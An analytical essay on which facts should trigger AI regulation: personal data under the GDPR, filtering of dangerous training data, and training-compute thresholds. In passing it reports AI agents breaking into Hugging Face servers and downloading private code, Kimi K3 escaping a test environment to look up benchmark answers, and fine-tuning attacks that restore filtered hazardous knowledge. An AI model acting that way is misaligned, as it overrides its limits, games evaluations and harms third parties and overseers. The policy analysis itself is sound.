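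One employee's agent would seldom reach these numbers, but a provider whose agents serve millions of customers easily could. An American hospital group that let its agents send 20,000 patients' files to a Chinese company's model would probably fall under the rule. If the group instead ran that company's open weights on its own servers, the files would not reach China, and the rule would not apply merely because the model was Chinese.

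### Personal data inside a model

Personal data appears in training text as well as in mailboxes and agents' memories. Developers train models on text about people who may never use an agent, and a model can sometimes reproduce parts of that text. If the model itself contains personal data, copying or running it may count as processing that data.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, concluded in its Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024 that authorities cannot treat every model trained on personal data as anonymous and must look at each case. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone, using any means they are reasonably likely to use, could extract personal data about the people in its training set or obtain it through ordinary queries. Under the opinion, legitimate interest can justify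 training, subject to the usual test. If a developer trained a model unlawfully, an authority may impose a fine or order the deletion of the data, and in some cases of the model itself. A company that deploys someone else's model should check, to an appropriate degree, whether the developer built it lawfully.

In July 2026 the EDPB adopted draft guidelines on web scraping (the automatic copying of web pages) for generative AI. Reed Smith's *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI* explains that accidentally collecting sensitive data is not automatically unlawful, but that developers need concrete safeguards before, during and after training. Filters, opt-out tools and measures against memorisation help to justify the scraping.

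The data trigger can reach a model's developer, as the EDPB's opinion says, but enforcement has been less successful. In December 2024 the Italian authority, which had briefly banned ChatGPT the year before, imposed the best-known penalty on this basis, fining OpenAI €15 million. Its reasons included that OpenAI had trained on users' data without first identifying an adequate legal ground and had not reported a data breach in March 2023. A court in Rome suspended the fine in 2025 and annulled it in March 2026.

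### The proposed changes to the GDPR

EU legislators are now arguing over how far the trigger should extend. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which had one part on AI and one on data. The AI part became the regulation that amended the AI Act this summer, while the data part has moved more slowly. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes a new definition under which information would not be personal for an organisation that cannot reasonably identify the person. A new Article 88c would also confirm that legitimate interest can be a legal basis for developing and operating AI systems, and another provision would allow leftover special-category data in training sets.

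The new definition drew on *EDPS v SRB*, a September 2025 ruling in which the Court of Justice held that pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names, is not always personal data for everyone. The head of the EDPS, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, objected that the proposal "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data" (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The Council, which represents the national governments, kept the existing definition in the position it agreed on 21 October 2026. An earlier Council draft had also dropped the Commission's changes to Article 22. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, welcomed that decision.

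The governments reversed their position on AI. Their April draft explicitly rejected Article 88c, as Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported, but the October text restores it as Article 88bis. The privacy campaign group noyb (2026), in *AI: EU Member States approve "digital expropriation" for AI companies*, argues that companies could now use almost any personal data "in the context of AI", including decades-old chats, without asking anyone. It dismisses the safeguards in the text as duties that already apply. White describes the provision more mildly, as clarifying the lawful ground while maintaining appropriate safeguards.

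Il Sole 24 Ore's *EU regulations* argues for naming legitimate interest in the GDPR as a ground for AI, because authorities already accept it but investors in European companies face a legal risk that foreign competitors avoid until the law says so. If the provision only confirms what authorities already accept, it changes little. The dispute is over whether a company would still have to weigh its interest against other people's rights, and whether those rights could prevail.

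Latvia raised a different objection, which is more relevant to drafting a trigger. In its March 2026 comments on the draft (collected in Council of the EU, 2026), it warned that an exception for a single technology risks undermining the GDPR's neutrality between technologies. Such an exception for AI would make using AI itself a trigger for lighter duties, giving companies a reason to describe ordinary data processing as AI.

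The Council and the European Parliament cannot begin negotiating until Parliament settles its own position. Its members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, a tracker run by campaigners.

### Is personal data the right thing to look at?

Nadezhda Purtova, a legal scholar, argued in *The Law of Everything* (2018) that the definition of personal data would eventually cover almost all information. The definition covers any information "relating to" an identifiable person, which includes data about them, data used to assess or influence them, and data whose use affects them. In a city that uses sensor data to steer people's behaviour, even weather readings could qualify. Purtova worried that a demanding set of duties that applied to everything would be impossible to comply with or enforce, and would lose respect as a result.

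Agents make it more likely that a personal data trigger will cover almost everything. They combine pieces of information from many sources, and their logs tie nearly every action to a user. *EDPS v SRB* sets some limit, because data that identifies someone for one company may not do so for another. This helps less with mailboxes than with databases, since removing the names from an email about a heart operation and a meeting in Valencia may not hide who wrote it. A better answer is that many of the GDPR's duties grow with the risk, so a broad trigger does little harm if trivial cases lead only to trivial duties. Small firms may doubt that the GDPR works this way in practice.

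Daniel Solove, an American privacy scholar, argues in *Data Is What Data Does* (2024) that the law should focus on use, harm and risk rather than on the nature of data. He particularly criticizes the special categories. Because software can infer health or religion from shopping and location, he argues, almost any data can be sensitive, and the special categories cannot be meaningfully separated from other data. Addresses are not in any of these categories, but they can be deadly if a stalker obtains them.

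This fits the mattress case well, because the woman was hurt by where the information went and what the shop might do with it. But a rule based on use has the same weakness with agents as one based on intended purpose. A rule based on harm would miss many cases because people, like the applicants who didn't get an interview, often never learn that they were harmed. A list of categories is crude, but a developer can build software that pauses for confirmation before sending anything that looks medical. Use and harm seem better suited to deciding how heavy a duty should be than whether there is one.

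The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, set out in 2004 and developed in *Privacy in Context* (2010), holds that a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of the setting the information came from. The theory describes each flow by its sender, its recipient, the person concerned, the type of information, and the terms on which it passes, such as confidentiality. The hospital's letter to its patient about her surgery follows the norms. Her agent could properly pass the same fact to a physiotherapist, but the note to the mattress shop changed the recipient and dropped the confidentiality. Contextual integrity distinguishes the physiotherapist from the shop, which a rule about health data in general cannot do. It also explains why the agent's remark about the customer's heart may have been acceptable in a hotel booking but was wrong in a negotiation.

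Critics object that the theory favours existing customs and that few customs yet govern what an agent may tell another company's agent. Nissenbaum allows that a new flow of information that breaks a norm may still be justified if it serves the purposes of the setting better than the old practice did. Vagueness is a more serious problem for a legislator, because a company could not tell whether such a law applied to it until someone had decided what the norms were. The theory is much more promising as a standard for agents to meet, and data protection law already contains a similar idea. The ICO expects organisations to use personal information in ways that people can reasonably expect. A law could apply whenever an agent handles personal data, which is easy to establish, and then require the agent's developer to test whether it sends information to recipients who should not have it.

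### Harms that involve no personal data

Improving these duties would not help with harms that don't involve personal data. The ICO's report on agents excludes job losses, environmental damage, effects on competition and "collective disempowerment" from its scope. Anthropic's shopkeeping agents nearly agreed to a trade in onion futures that would have been illegal without involving anyone's private information. The small security firm that made an open model dangerous could have trained it only on software code.

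OpenAI's agents reached customer datasets when they broke into Hugging Face. If any of those datasets held personal data under the GDPR, the duty to report the breach would have fallen on the victims, Hugging Face or its customers. The Commission's proposal for the Digital Omnibus would limit that duty to breaches likely to pose a high risk and extend the deadline from 72 to 96 hours. The agents also downloaded private code repositories, which usually record programmers' names and email addresses. The GDPR might have applied to those as well, but its duties would have protected the programmers' contact details and done nothing about the agents' ability to break into servers.

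## Triggering duties by what a model is trained on

A law can also base duties on the content of a model's training data, whether or not that data concerns a person. This would cover the small security firm that fine-tuned an open model on software flaws. The premise is that a model gets its abilities from its training data, so controlling the data controls the abilities. Experiments support this fairly well for specialised knowledge of biology, but the evidence is much weaker for hacking.

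Existing laws only require developers to describe their training data. Some biosecurity researchers want to go further and restrict who can obtain the most dangerous data.

### Laws that require disclosure

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The Commission's template covers the main datasets and the web domains the provider scraped most heavily. Providers of open-weight models must publish a summary too.

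California's AB 2013 has required something similar since 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI systems released to the public since January 2022, including free ones, whatever the developer's size. As Popular AI explains in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), developers must address twelve topics, such as where the data came from, whether it includes copyrighted or personal material, when they collected it, and whether and why they cleaned it. Anyone who substantially modifies a system, for instance by fine-tuning it, also counts as a developer.

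Under both laws, the duty begins when a company releases a model or system, whether or not the training data includes dangerous content. The company only has to describe the data, and the description can be very general. OpenAI's Californian summary groups the data for all its systems into broad sources such as public material, partnerships and users. None of the twelve topics in California's law is specifically about material on weapons or hacking, though a developer that filtered out such material could report this as cleaning. The law also exempts systems used solely for security and integrity, so the eight-person security firm might not have to publish anything.

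Even this much disclosure led Elon Musk's company xAI to sue California on 29 December 2025 (Goodwin, 2026). xAI argues that the state is compelling it to speak, that the law is too vague, and that even a partial list of sources could help rivals. In March a federal judge refused to suspend the law for xAI while the case continued, criticising the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November but had not ruled by 28 November. The Knight Institute, which advocates for free speech, argues in a brief supporting the law that courts should review accurate disclosures about commercial products less strictly (summarised in *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). If xAI wins, legislators would find it harder to demand the details that a safety regulator needs, such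 as which documents a developer removed and how it checked the result.

### Proposals to restrict dangerous data

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and Hanke, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels for pathogen data, based on how much each type of data is likely to contribute to dangerous abilities in a model trained on it. More than 100 researchers endorsed controls of this kind after a conference marking the 50th anniversary of Asilomar, the 1975 meeting where biologists agreed on precautions for genetic engineering. *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (Axios, 2026) compares the idea to the way governments protect health records. Most biological data would stay open, with limits only on a narrow band of data that would make misuse materially easier.

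A legislator could make the upper levels a trigger, so that anyone who held such data or trained a model on it would have extra duties. The trigger would apply to small specialised models as well as large ones. This matters because scientists are combining biological models with general-purpose models and agents, as Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026) point out in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*. A general-purpose agent could then use a biological ability that its own model never had.

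The proposal works mainly for data that is not yet public, because nobody can recall a file once it has spread online. It would also be hard to apply during an epidemic, when researchers everywhere urgently need data on a dangerous virus and the case for restricting that data is strongest. Any exception would have to take effect within days.

### What filtering does to a model

Developers can also leave dangerous material out of their own training data. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that most leading AI companies already do some basic filtering. If developers instead train on everything and suppress the dangerous knowledge afterwards, the suppression doesn't last. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), a few hundred steps of fine-tuning can restore the suppressed ability at negligible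 cost.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the filtering of training data. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and each on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). One model was trained on all the text, and the others on text from which the researchers had removed documents related to biological weapons. As a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, they used fairly harmless material, including questions on virology and genetic engineering.

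Software first flagged every document containing at least two terms from a list that included "pathogen". The stronger filter removed all the flagged documents, which made up 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage with more specialised text. A weaker version passed the flagged documents from the final stage to a classifier, a small model trained partly on examples that experts had labelled. It removed only 4.96% of the documents in that stage because the classifier classified nearly half of the flagged ones as acceptable. A legal definition of hazardous data based on keywords would probably also cover a lot of ordinary science.

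Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the target subjects. The filtered models did no better than chance when O'Brien and colleagues scored each answer separately, which kept the models from comparing options. They also did worse than the unfiltered model on ordinary multiple-choice questions, although the best methods for suppressing knowledge after training lowered scores slightly more. The researchers found no apparent net loss of ability outside biology.

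The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models treated after training. Even fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid the post-training treatment, but it did not improve the filtered models' knowledge of the target subjects. Many companies fine-tune open models for innocent reasons, so a safeguard they could remove by accident would be of little use.

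Later work has made the missing knowledge even harder to restore. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered out medical text and also periodically adjusted the model during training to make it worse at predicting such text. Bringing a one-billion-parameter model up to the level of an unfiltered one then took an attacker more than 20 times as much medical text as it did after filtering alone.

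These models are hundreds of times smaller than the largest open ones, and filtering a commercial developer's data is harder. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists high costs, filtering errors and damage to data quality among the difficulties. Models can also learn things that seem to be missing from their data, as researchers found with early language models. One response is to filter individual tokens rather than whole documents, since a mostly harmless document may contain a few dangerous lines.

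Filtering also works better for some abilities than for others. In earlier experiments by other researchers, models trained on less toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate into producing toxic text. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering suits precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests. Hacking is harder to classify because it requires both specialised knowledge and general programming skill.

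### Kimi K3.1 Pro and general skill

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced the results of filtering hacking material out of the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a commercial model whose weights it planned to publish by 4 November. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) gives the fullest account. Moonshot had noticed that the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws, which the company had not set out to teach. It traced the ability to security material in a general dataset used midway through training and to a set of security tasks in the reinforcement learning stage, where a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Moonshot removed both and kept the general programming tasks.

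Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, while the released version solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved only 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

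The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the model kept about five-sixths of its gain over Kimi K3, so most of the improvement must have come from elsewhere, most likely from general programming skill. To exploit a flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out how it handles an unexpected input, write a program and correct that program when it fails. Developers train models to do all of this for ordinary software work, and Moonshot could hardly remove these skills without damaging a product it sells for programming.

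Some of the model's hacking ability may come from Kimi K3's original training data. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with further training. If so, it probably kept whatever Kimi K3 had learned about hacking. Filtering the original data as well might have lowered the score further, as starting from scratch did for biology, but the experiment would be very expensive for a model this size.

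Suppose a law imposed duties on every model trained on cyberattack material. Moonshot could argue that the law did not cover K3.1 Pro, which solved 81% of the tasks, because the company had removed that material from its training data. The law might still cover Kimi K3, which solved a third of them. By doing what the law encouraged, Moonshot would have left the more dangerous model with fewer duties.

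Moonshot has a different standard. It aims not to release open weights that would push hacking ability beyond what already exists, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Moonshot reports that a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7% on the same test. Because this standard compares what models can do, a regulator would have to test the model rather than inspect its data.

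### What an agent can look up

Filtering affects only what a model learns during training, but an agent can also use a search engine. O'Brien and colleagues tested filtered models on 1,000 biology questions based on the summaries of scientific papers. The models answered well when given the relevant summary, which an agent with a web browser can often find by itself. In August 2026, Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment and looked up a benchmark's answers online.

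Circuit breaking, which disrupts how a model processes certain subjects, stopped the models from using the summaries. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned a model and supplied the text.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can give a model a search tool can also search for themselves, so the model may add little. This is true of looking up a single fact, but less so of reading two hundred papers, choosing between methods and working out why an experiment failed, because a novice could find the papers but might not understand them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, warns that the software around a model can increase its biological abilities and may get around limits on the model itself. In recent evaluations, agents have completed multi-step tasks that included designing DNA fragments and automating laboratory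 equipment.

A trigger based on training data depends on what a developer did months before an agent runs, whereas the GDPR applies as soon as the agent opens a mailbox. An integrator that connects a model trained on filtered data to a library of virology papers would not set off the trigger, because it has not trained anything. A drafter could extend the trigger to any hazardous material that an agent can reach while it runs, but if that included the open web, the law would cover every agent with a browser.

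Restricting the data at its source avoids this problem. If a laboratory checks who may open a dataset, it can keep out a stranger's agent as well as a developer collecting training data. O'Brien and colleagues also see a use here for models filtered to exclude dangerous knowledge. A provider could put that knowledge in a separate database, which the model could consult only when working for trusted users. This would not work for open-weight models, because anyone could connect the model to their own copy of the material.

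### Raising the cost of dangerous knowledge

A safeguard can be worthwhile even if a determined attacker can defeat it. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, the filtering classifier used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. The attack also needed little computing power, with each fine-tuning run taking about 17 hours on two Nvidia chips. The greater obstacle for an attacker may be finding good text to train on. The 24,453 documents used in the attacks came from a project whose datasets and tests cost its creators more than $200,000. O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help, and that truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble than their stand-in. But they acknowledge that nobody knows how much effort an effective dataset would take.

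This obstacle is greatest where good data is scarce. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), which summarises a report by the US National Academies, explains that high-quality biological datasets are rare outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures. If only a few laboratories have the results a dangerous model would need, controlling access to those results could delay an attacker considerably. However, anyone who obtains the data can still add it to a finished model through further training. Researchers have improved some of the risky abilities of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, by fine-tuning it on virus genomes its developers had left out.

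Hacking material is much easier to find. Public websites describe thousands of software flaws, and defenders need those descriptions to repair their systems. The security firm with eight employees would also have its own reports on clients' software. If the original developer had filtered every mention of hacking out of the open model's training data, the firm could have restored much of it by training the model on files it already had.

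## Triggering duties by training compute

A list of dangerous datasets would not cover a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro, which kept most of its hacking ability without training on the hacking material. Legislators in the EU and the United States have instead used training compute as a proxy for how capable a model is likely to be. They measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP) and write the totals as powers of ten, so a model trained with 10^26 FLOP took ten times as much computation as one trained with 10^25.

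### Why legislators chose compute

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gave what became the standard defence of this trigger. The defence starts from scaling laws, the finding that a model's prediction errors fall in a regular way as developers train larger models on more data. A model that makes fewer errors is usually more capable, and a more capable model does more harm if someone misuses it or it fails.

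Training compute is less closely linked to any particular ability than to overall capability. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, gives the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Smaller versions could barely do arithmetic, and the ability improved sharply at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. A regulator can therefore use compute to estimate roughly how capable a model will be, but not to predict whether it will be good at hacking.

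Compute is also practical because a developer can estimate it before training begins. Test results come later, and the number of users is unknown until after release. Large training runs are expensive, so a high threshold leaves out universities and small firms. Heim and Koessler add that the threshold is fairly hard to dodge, since using less compute generally produces a weaker model.

Outsiders can also check the figure, at least in principle. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, an AI chip from 2020, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. To reach 10^25 operations, a developer would need about 1,000 of these chips for a year, or 2,500 at a more realistic 40% of full speed. A cloud company that rents out that many chips has billing records that could be used to check the developer's figure.

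*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the US and the UK all relied on training compute figures that companies reported themselves, and that none had an independent technical way to verify them. Billing records do not cover a company's own data centres, and if a training run is split among several cloud providers, no single provider's records would show the total.

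### The thresholds in force

| Training compute | Where it applies | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | European Commission guidelines | The model probably counts as general-purpose, if it generates language, or images or video from text |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | The model is presumed to pose systemic risk; its provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure |
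| 10^26 operations | California's SB 53 | The developer must publish transparency reports and report critical incidents, with heavier duties if it also passes a revenue test |

The lowest figure is the least firm. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* describes it as an "indicative criterion", set at roughly the compute needed to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large dataset. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the guidelines are not binding, but that the Commission will base its enforcement on them unless the EU's Court of Justice interprets the Act differently.

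The American threshold of 10^26 operations comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required developers to tell the federal government about models above it and to share their safety test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California then used the same number in SB 53, although Governor Newsom had seemed sceptical of compute thresholds a year earlier. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* quotes him asking, around the time he vetoed SB 1047, whether the law should depend on computations or on "the system's actual risks".

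This summer's amendments to the AI Act kept the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and the US is now debating whether a federal law should adopt it. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attacked a proposed 10^25 cutoff on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for federal safety legislation. The leading models now take about 10^27 FLOP to train, a hundred times the proposed cutoff. Sacks argued that the rules would therefore cover smaller developers with less capable models, who could less easily afford the costs than the big laboratories.

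### Estimating a model's training compute

There are two common ways to estimate training compute. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, call them the hardware-based and the parameter-based approach. The first multiplies the number of chips by their speed and running time, as in the A100 example. The second needs only two facts about the model:

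training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations that training takes per parameter for each token. The model first makes a prediction, which takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The training software then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations per parameter.

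Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This is nearly four times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, but well below California's.

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model released later that year, needs more care because it is a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model divides most of its parameters into groups, called experts, and uses only a few groups for any one token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters in total, of which 37 billion are active at a time. Only the active ones do any arithmetic, so only they go into the formula. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the estimate is:

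6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek-V3's training compute is therefore a third of the EU's threshold. Wrongly counting all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10^25 floating-point operations, well above the threshold.

In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 beat the Llama model on most benchmarks, though it was trained with less than a tenth of the compute. The AI Act nonetheless presumes that the Llama model poses systemic risk, but not that V3 does.

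### Modified models and the one-third rule

Many companies train an open model further instead of building their own. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to train the model on another 5.2 trillion tokens.

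Often the modifying company cannot know how much compute was used to train the original model. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that the company should then use a third of the legal threshold. This is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24, if the original is a systemic-risk model, and a third of 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models. A developer that keeps its figures secret thus lowers the amount of compute at which customers who modify its model become providers. If Meta had not published the numbers for Llama, a company modifying it would have become a provider with about a quarter of the compute it needs now.

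The security firm with eight employees, which made an open model dangerous by training it on software flaws, would fall far below both figures. If it trained Llama 3.1 405B on 300 million tokens, the number O'Brien and colleagues used in their attacks on filtered models, the formula gives about 7 × 10^20 FLOP, or about 1/17,000 of what the one-third rule requires. The rule is based on the reasonable assumption that a lot of further training makes a very different model, but a little training on the right material can also make a harmless model dangerous. Lowering the fraction enough to cover this firm would make almost everyone who fine-tunes a model a provider.

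SB 1047 used a fixed number instead of a fraction. A covered model fine-tuned with more than 3 × 10^25 operations would have become a separate covered model. The eight-person firm would have stayed far below that threshold too.

### What goes into the count

The formula gives the compute for one training run, but making a finished model takes more than that. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, published estimates usually count only the final pre-training run, in which the model learns from a huge body of general text, and omit earlier test runs and later fine-tuning. By contrast, one of the AI Act's recitals, which explain how to read the law, includes compute used for all activities meant to improve the model's capabilities before deployment, including pre-training, fine-tuning and synthetic data generation.

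Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 that regulators should count only pre-training compute. The scaling laws describe pre-training, and fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total, or 14% in the largest case they knew of. Other companies also fine-tune the same model repeatedly, and recalculating the total each time would be impractical. But Heim and Koessler also cited estimates that improvements after pre-training can be equivalent to multiplying training compute by 5 to 20. If so, including those operations in the count would do little to capture their effect, because a small number of them can improve a model substantially.

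A year later, Erben, Heim and colleagues took a broader view in the Commission study. They recommend counting all computation that directly contributes to changes in the released model's parameters, with specific exceptions. They acknowledge that they would probably have recommended something different a year earlier. Developers had since begun to release reasoning models, and all except DeepSeek had disclosed little about how they trained them.

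Under this rule, the compute used in a failed run would not count if the developer discarded the weights, even if its engineers learned a great deal from the failure. If they resumed training from a copy saved halfway through the run, the compute used up to that point would count.

Synthetic data, meaning training text written by another model, can change the total much more. Generating text requires only the prediction step, which takes about two operations per active parameter for each token. Having Llama 3.1 405B write a trillion tokens would therefore take about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, while training a model with 8 billion parameters on that text would take only 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP. The small model is below the EU's threshold for a general-purpose model if only its training is counted, but including the generation step makes the total about 18 times as high and puts the model above the threshold.

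A developer might use this text for distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one. The developer then has to decide whether to count the large model's training compute too. Adding Llama's 3.8 × 10^25 operations would push the 8-billion-parameter model over the threshold for systemic risk, which seems excessive for a model that can run on a laptop. Leaving them out ignores where much of the small model's ability came from. If the large model belongs to a competitor, the developer may not even know the figure.

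Reinforcement learning raises a similar problem because generating the model's many attempts at a task can take more computation than adjusting the parameters afterwards, but looks just like ordinary use of the model. SB 53 partly settles this by expressly counting the computation used for reinforcement learning and fine-tuning that the developer applies to an earlier model.

Developers can also merge two models by averaging their parameters, which takes almost no compute. If a base model took 8 × 10^24 FLOP and two fine-tuned versions each took another 5 × 10^23, adding the versions' totals gives 1.7 × 10^25 but counts the base model twice. Counting it once gives 9 × 10^24, just below the EU's threshold. Erben and colleagues suggest ways to attribute compute for merged and distilled models, but conclude that the Act's phrase "cumulative compute" still needs clarification.

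### Four ways to stay below the line

Even if training compute were counted perfectly, a threshold would miss some capable models. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) identifies four techniques that could give a developer a highly capable model without crossing a threshold.

A developer can stay below a compute threshold by fine-tuning a smaller model that somebody has already trained, or by reusing parts of existing models and training only what is new. It can also train a small model, add parameters and continue training, which can take less compute than training the large model from the start. A regulator can limit all three methods by counting the compute that went into the earlier models, as the EU's cumulative approach tries to do, provided that somebody knows the figures.

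The remaining technique is to use more inference compute, the computing power used when a trained model runs. A reasoning model can work through a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. A developer can also have a model try a problem a hundred times and pick the best result, or combine the answers of several models. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives illustrative figures for the possible effect. A capability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers straight away might take only 10^24 in one that uses more inference compute. Pistillo and Villalobos caution that the amount of training compute that inference can replace probably differs from task to task.

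Agents depend heavily on inference. The shop owner's agent had to run its model at least once for each of its forty steps. Someone could let it take four thousand steps, or run a hundred copies at once, without increasing the model's training compute.

### Why no law counts inference compute

Ansari reviewed the EU, American and British approaches to compute thresholds and found that none attached any duty to inference. This is partly because the drafters of the AI Act and the American executive order were writing when developers improved their models mainly by training bigger ones. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that this period might be ending, as leading laboratories were reportedly disappointed with their latest large training runs and turned to reasoning instead. If the leading models now take about 10^27 FLOP to train, training compute has kept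 growing. But developers have also added reasoning, so the same amount of training now produces a more capable model than it did when legislators chose the thresholds.

It is also hard to know what a law should count. A model's total inference compute would mostly measure its popularity. A long agent task processing ten million tokens with DeepSeek-V3's 37 billion active parameters would take about 7 × 10^17 FLOP, a tiny fraction of the model's training compute. Five million such tasks would take more compute than training did, but the model would be no more dangerous during the last task than during the first.

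Compute per task would be a more relevant trigger, but users often set it, long after release. The provider would have to apply a limit to every request, and a model with open weights may run without a provider involved. Checking individual requests also intrudes on users' privacy much more than checking a training run does.

Ansari assessed twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and found that fifteen rest on technology that a major provider already uses commercially. The methods work best when the provider cooperates and the user isn't very skilled. None was adequate against a state running the models itself, and fine-tuning can remove safeguards built into a model. A law could plausibly require large providers to detect when a customer starts running thousands of agents at once, but the drafter would still need a trigger to decide which providers have this duty to monitor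 use.

### How many models cross each line

A fixed threshold covers more models each year as training runs use more compute. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) put the number of publicly available models above 10^25 FLOP at about 30 in April 2025, with two above 10^26. They projected global AI compute use, estimated the share that would go into training released models, and divided that share among models of different sizes based on the pattern from 2017 to 2023.

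| Threshold | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

A regulator may have to supervise more or fewer models than Kumar and Manning counted. The database of notable models they used leaves out many lesser-known ones, and they did not count versions that other companies had modified. However, some of the models they counted are available only outside the EU, and it is unclear whether image and video generators qualify as general-purpose models.

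The April 2025 count is now well out of date, but the training compute of the largest models has grown roughly as expected. Kumar and Manning took the largest model of 2024 to be OpenAI's GPT-4o, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and noted that training compute had been growing by a factor of four to five a year. Two more years at that rate would give between 6 × 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP, close to the figure EconoTimes reports for today's leading models.

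Kumar and Manning also tried a moving threshold, which covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest so far. Their median forecast is that it would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year until 2028. Erben and colleagues think compute thresholds are good for identifying a similar number, the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The largest models are at 10^27, so California's fixed threshold of 10^26 currently covers about the same models as the moving one, while the EU's covers many more.

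### Hooker's objections and the replies

In 2024, machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker made the best-known case against compute thresholds. She argued that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable and that more compute does not always mean more risk. Thresholds also don't account for what happens after training, and may quickly become obsolete.

The evidence since then mostly supports her on the first and last points. DeepSeek-V3 matched a model trained with more than ten times as much compute. According to research cited in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute about every nine months. At that rate, the gain would be tenfold in the thirty months since the EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024, and an ability that took 10^25 FLOP then would take about 10^24 now.

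Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy but reply that Hooker misjudges what the thresholds are for. They say a threshold should be an "initial filter" that selects models for closer scrutiny, such as notification, testing and risk assessment. The results should then determine what safeguards the developer needs. If a model proves harmless, its developer has lost some time and money on tests but can still release it.

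Transformer also argues that if regulators dropped the compute filter and looked directly at dangerous abilities, every developer would have to test every model, including thousands that almost certainly can't do anything dangerous. Many startups could not afford this testing, though large companies could.

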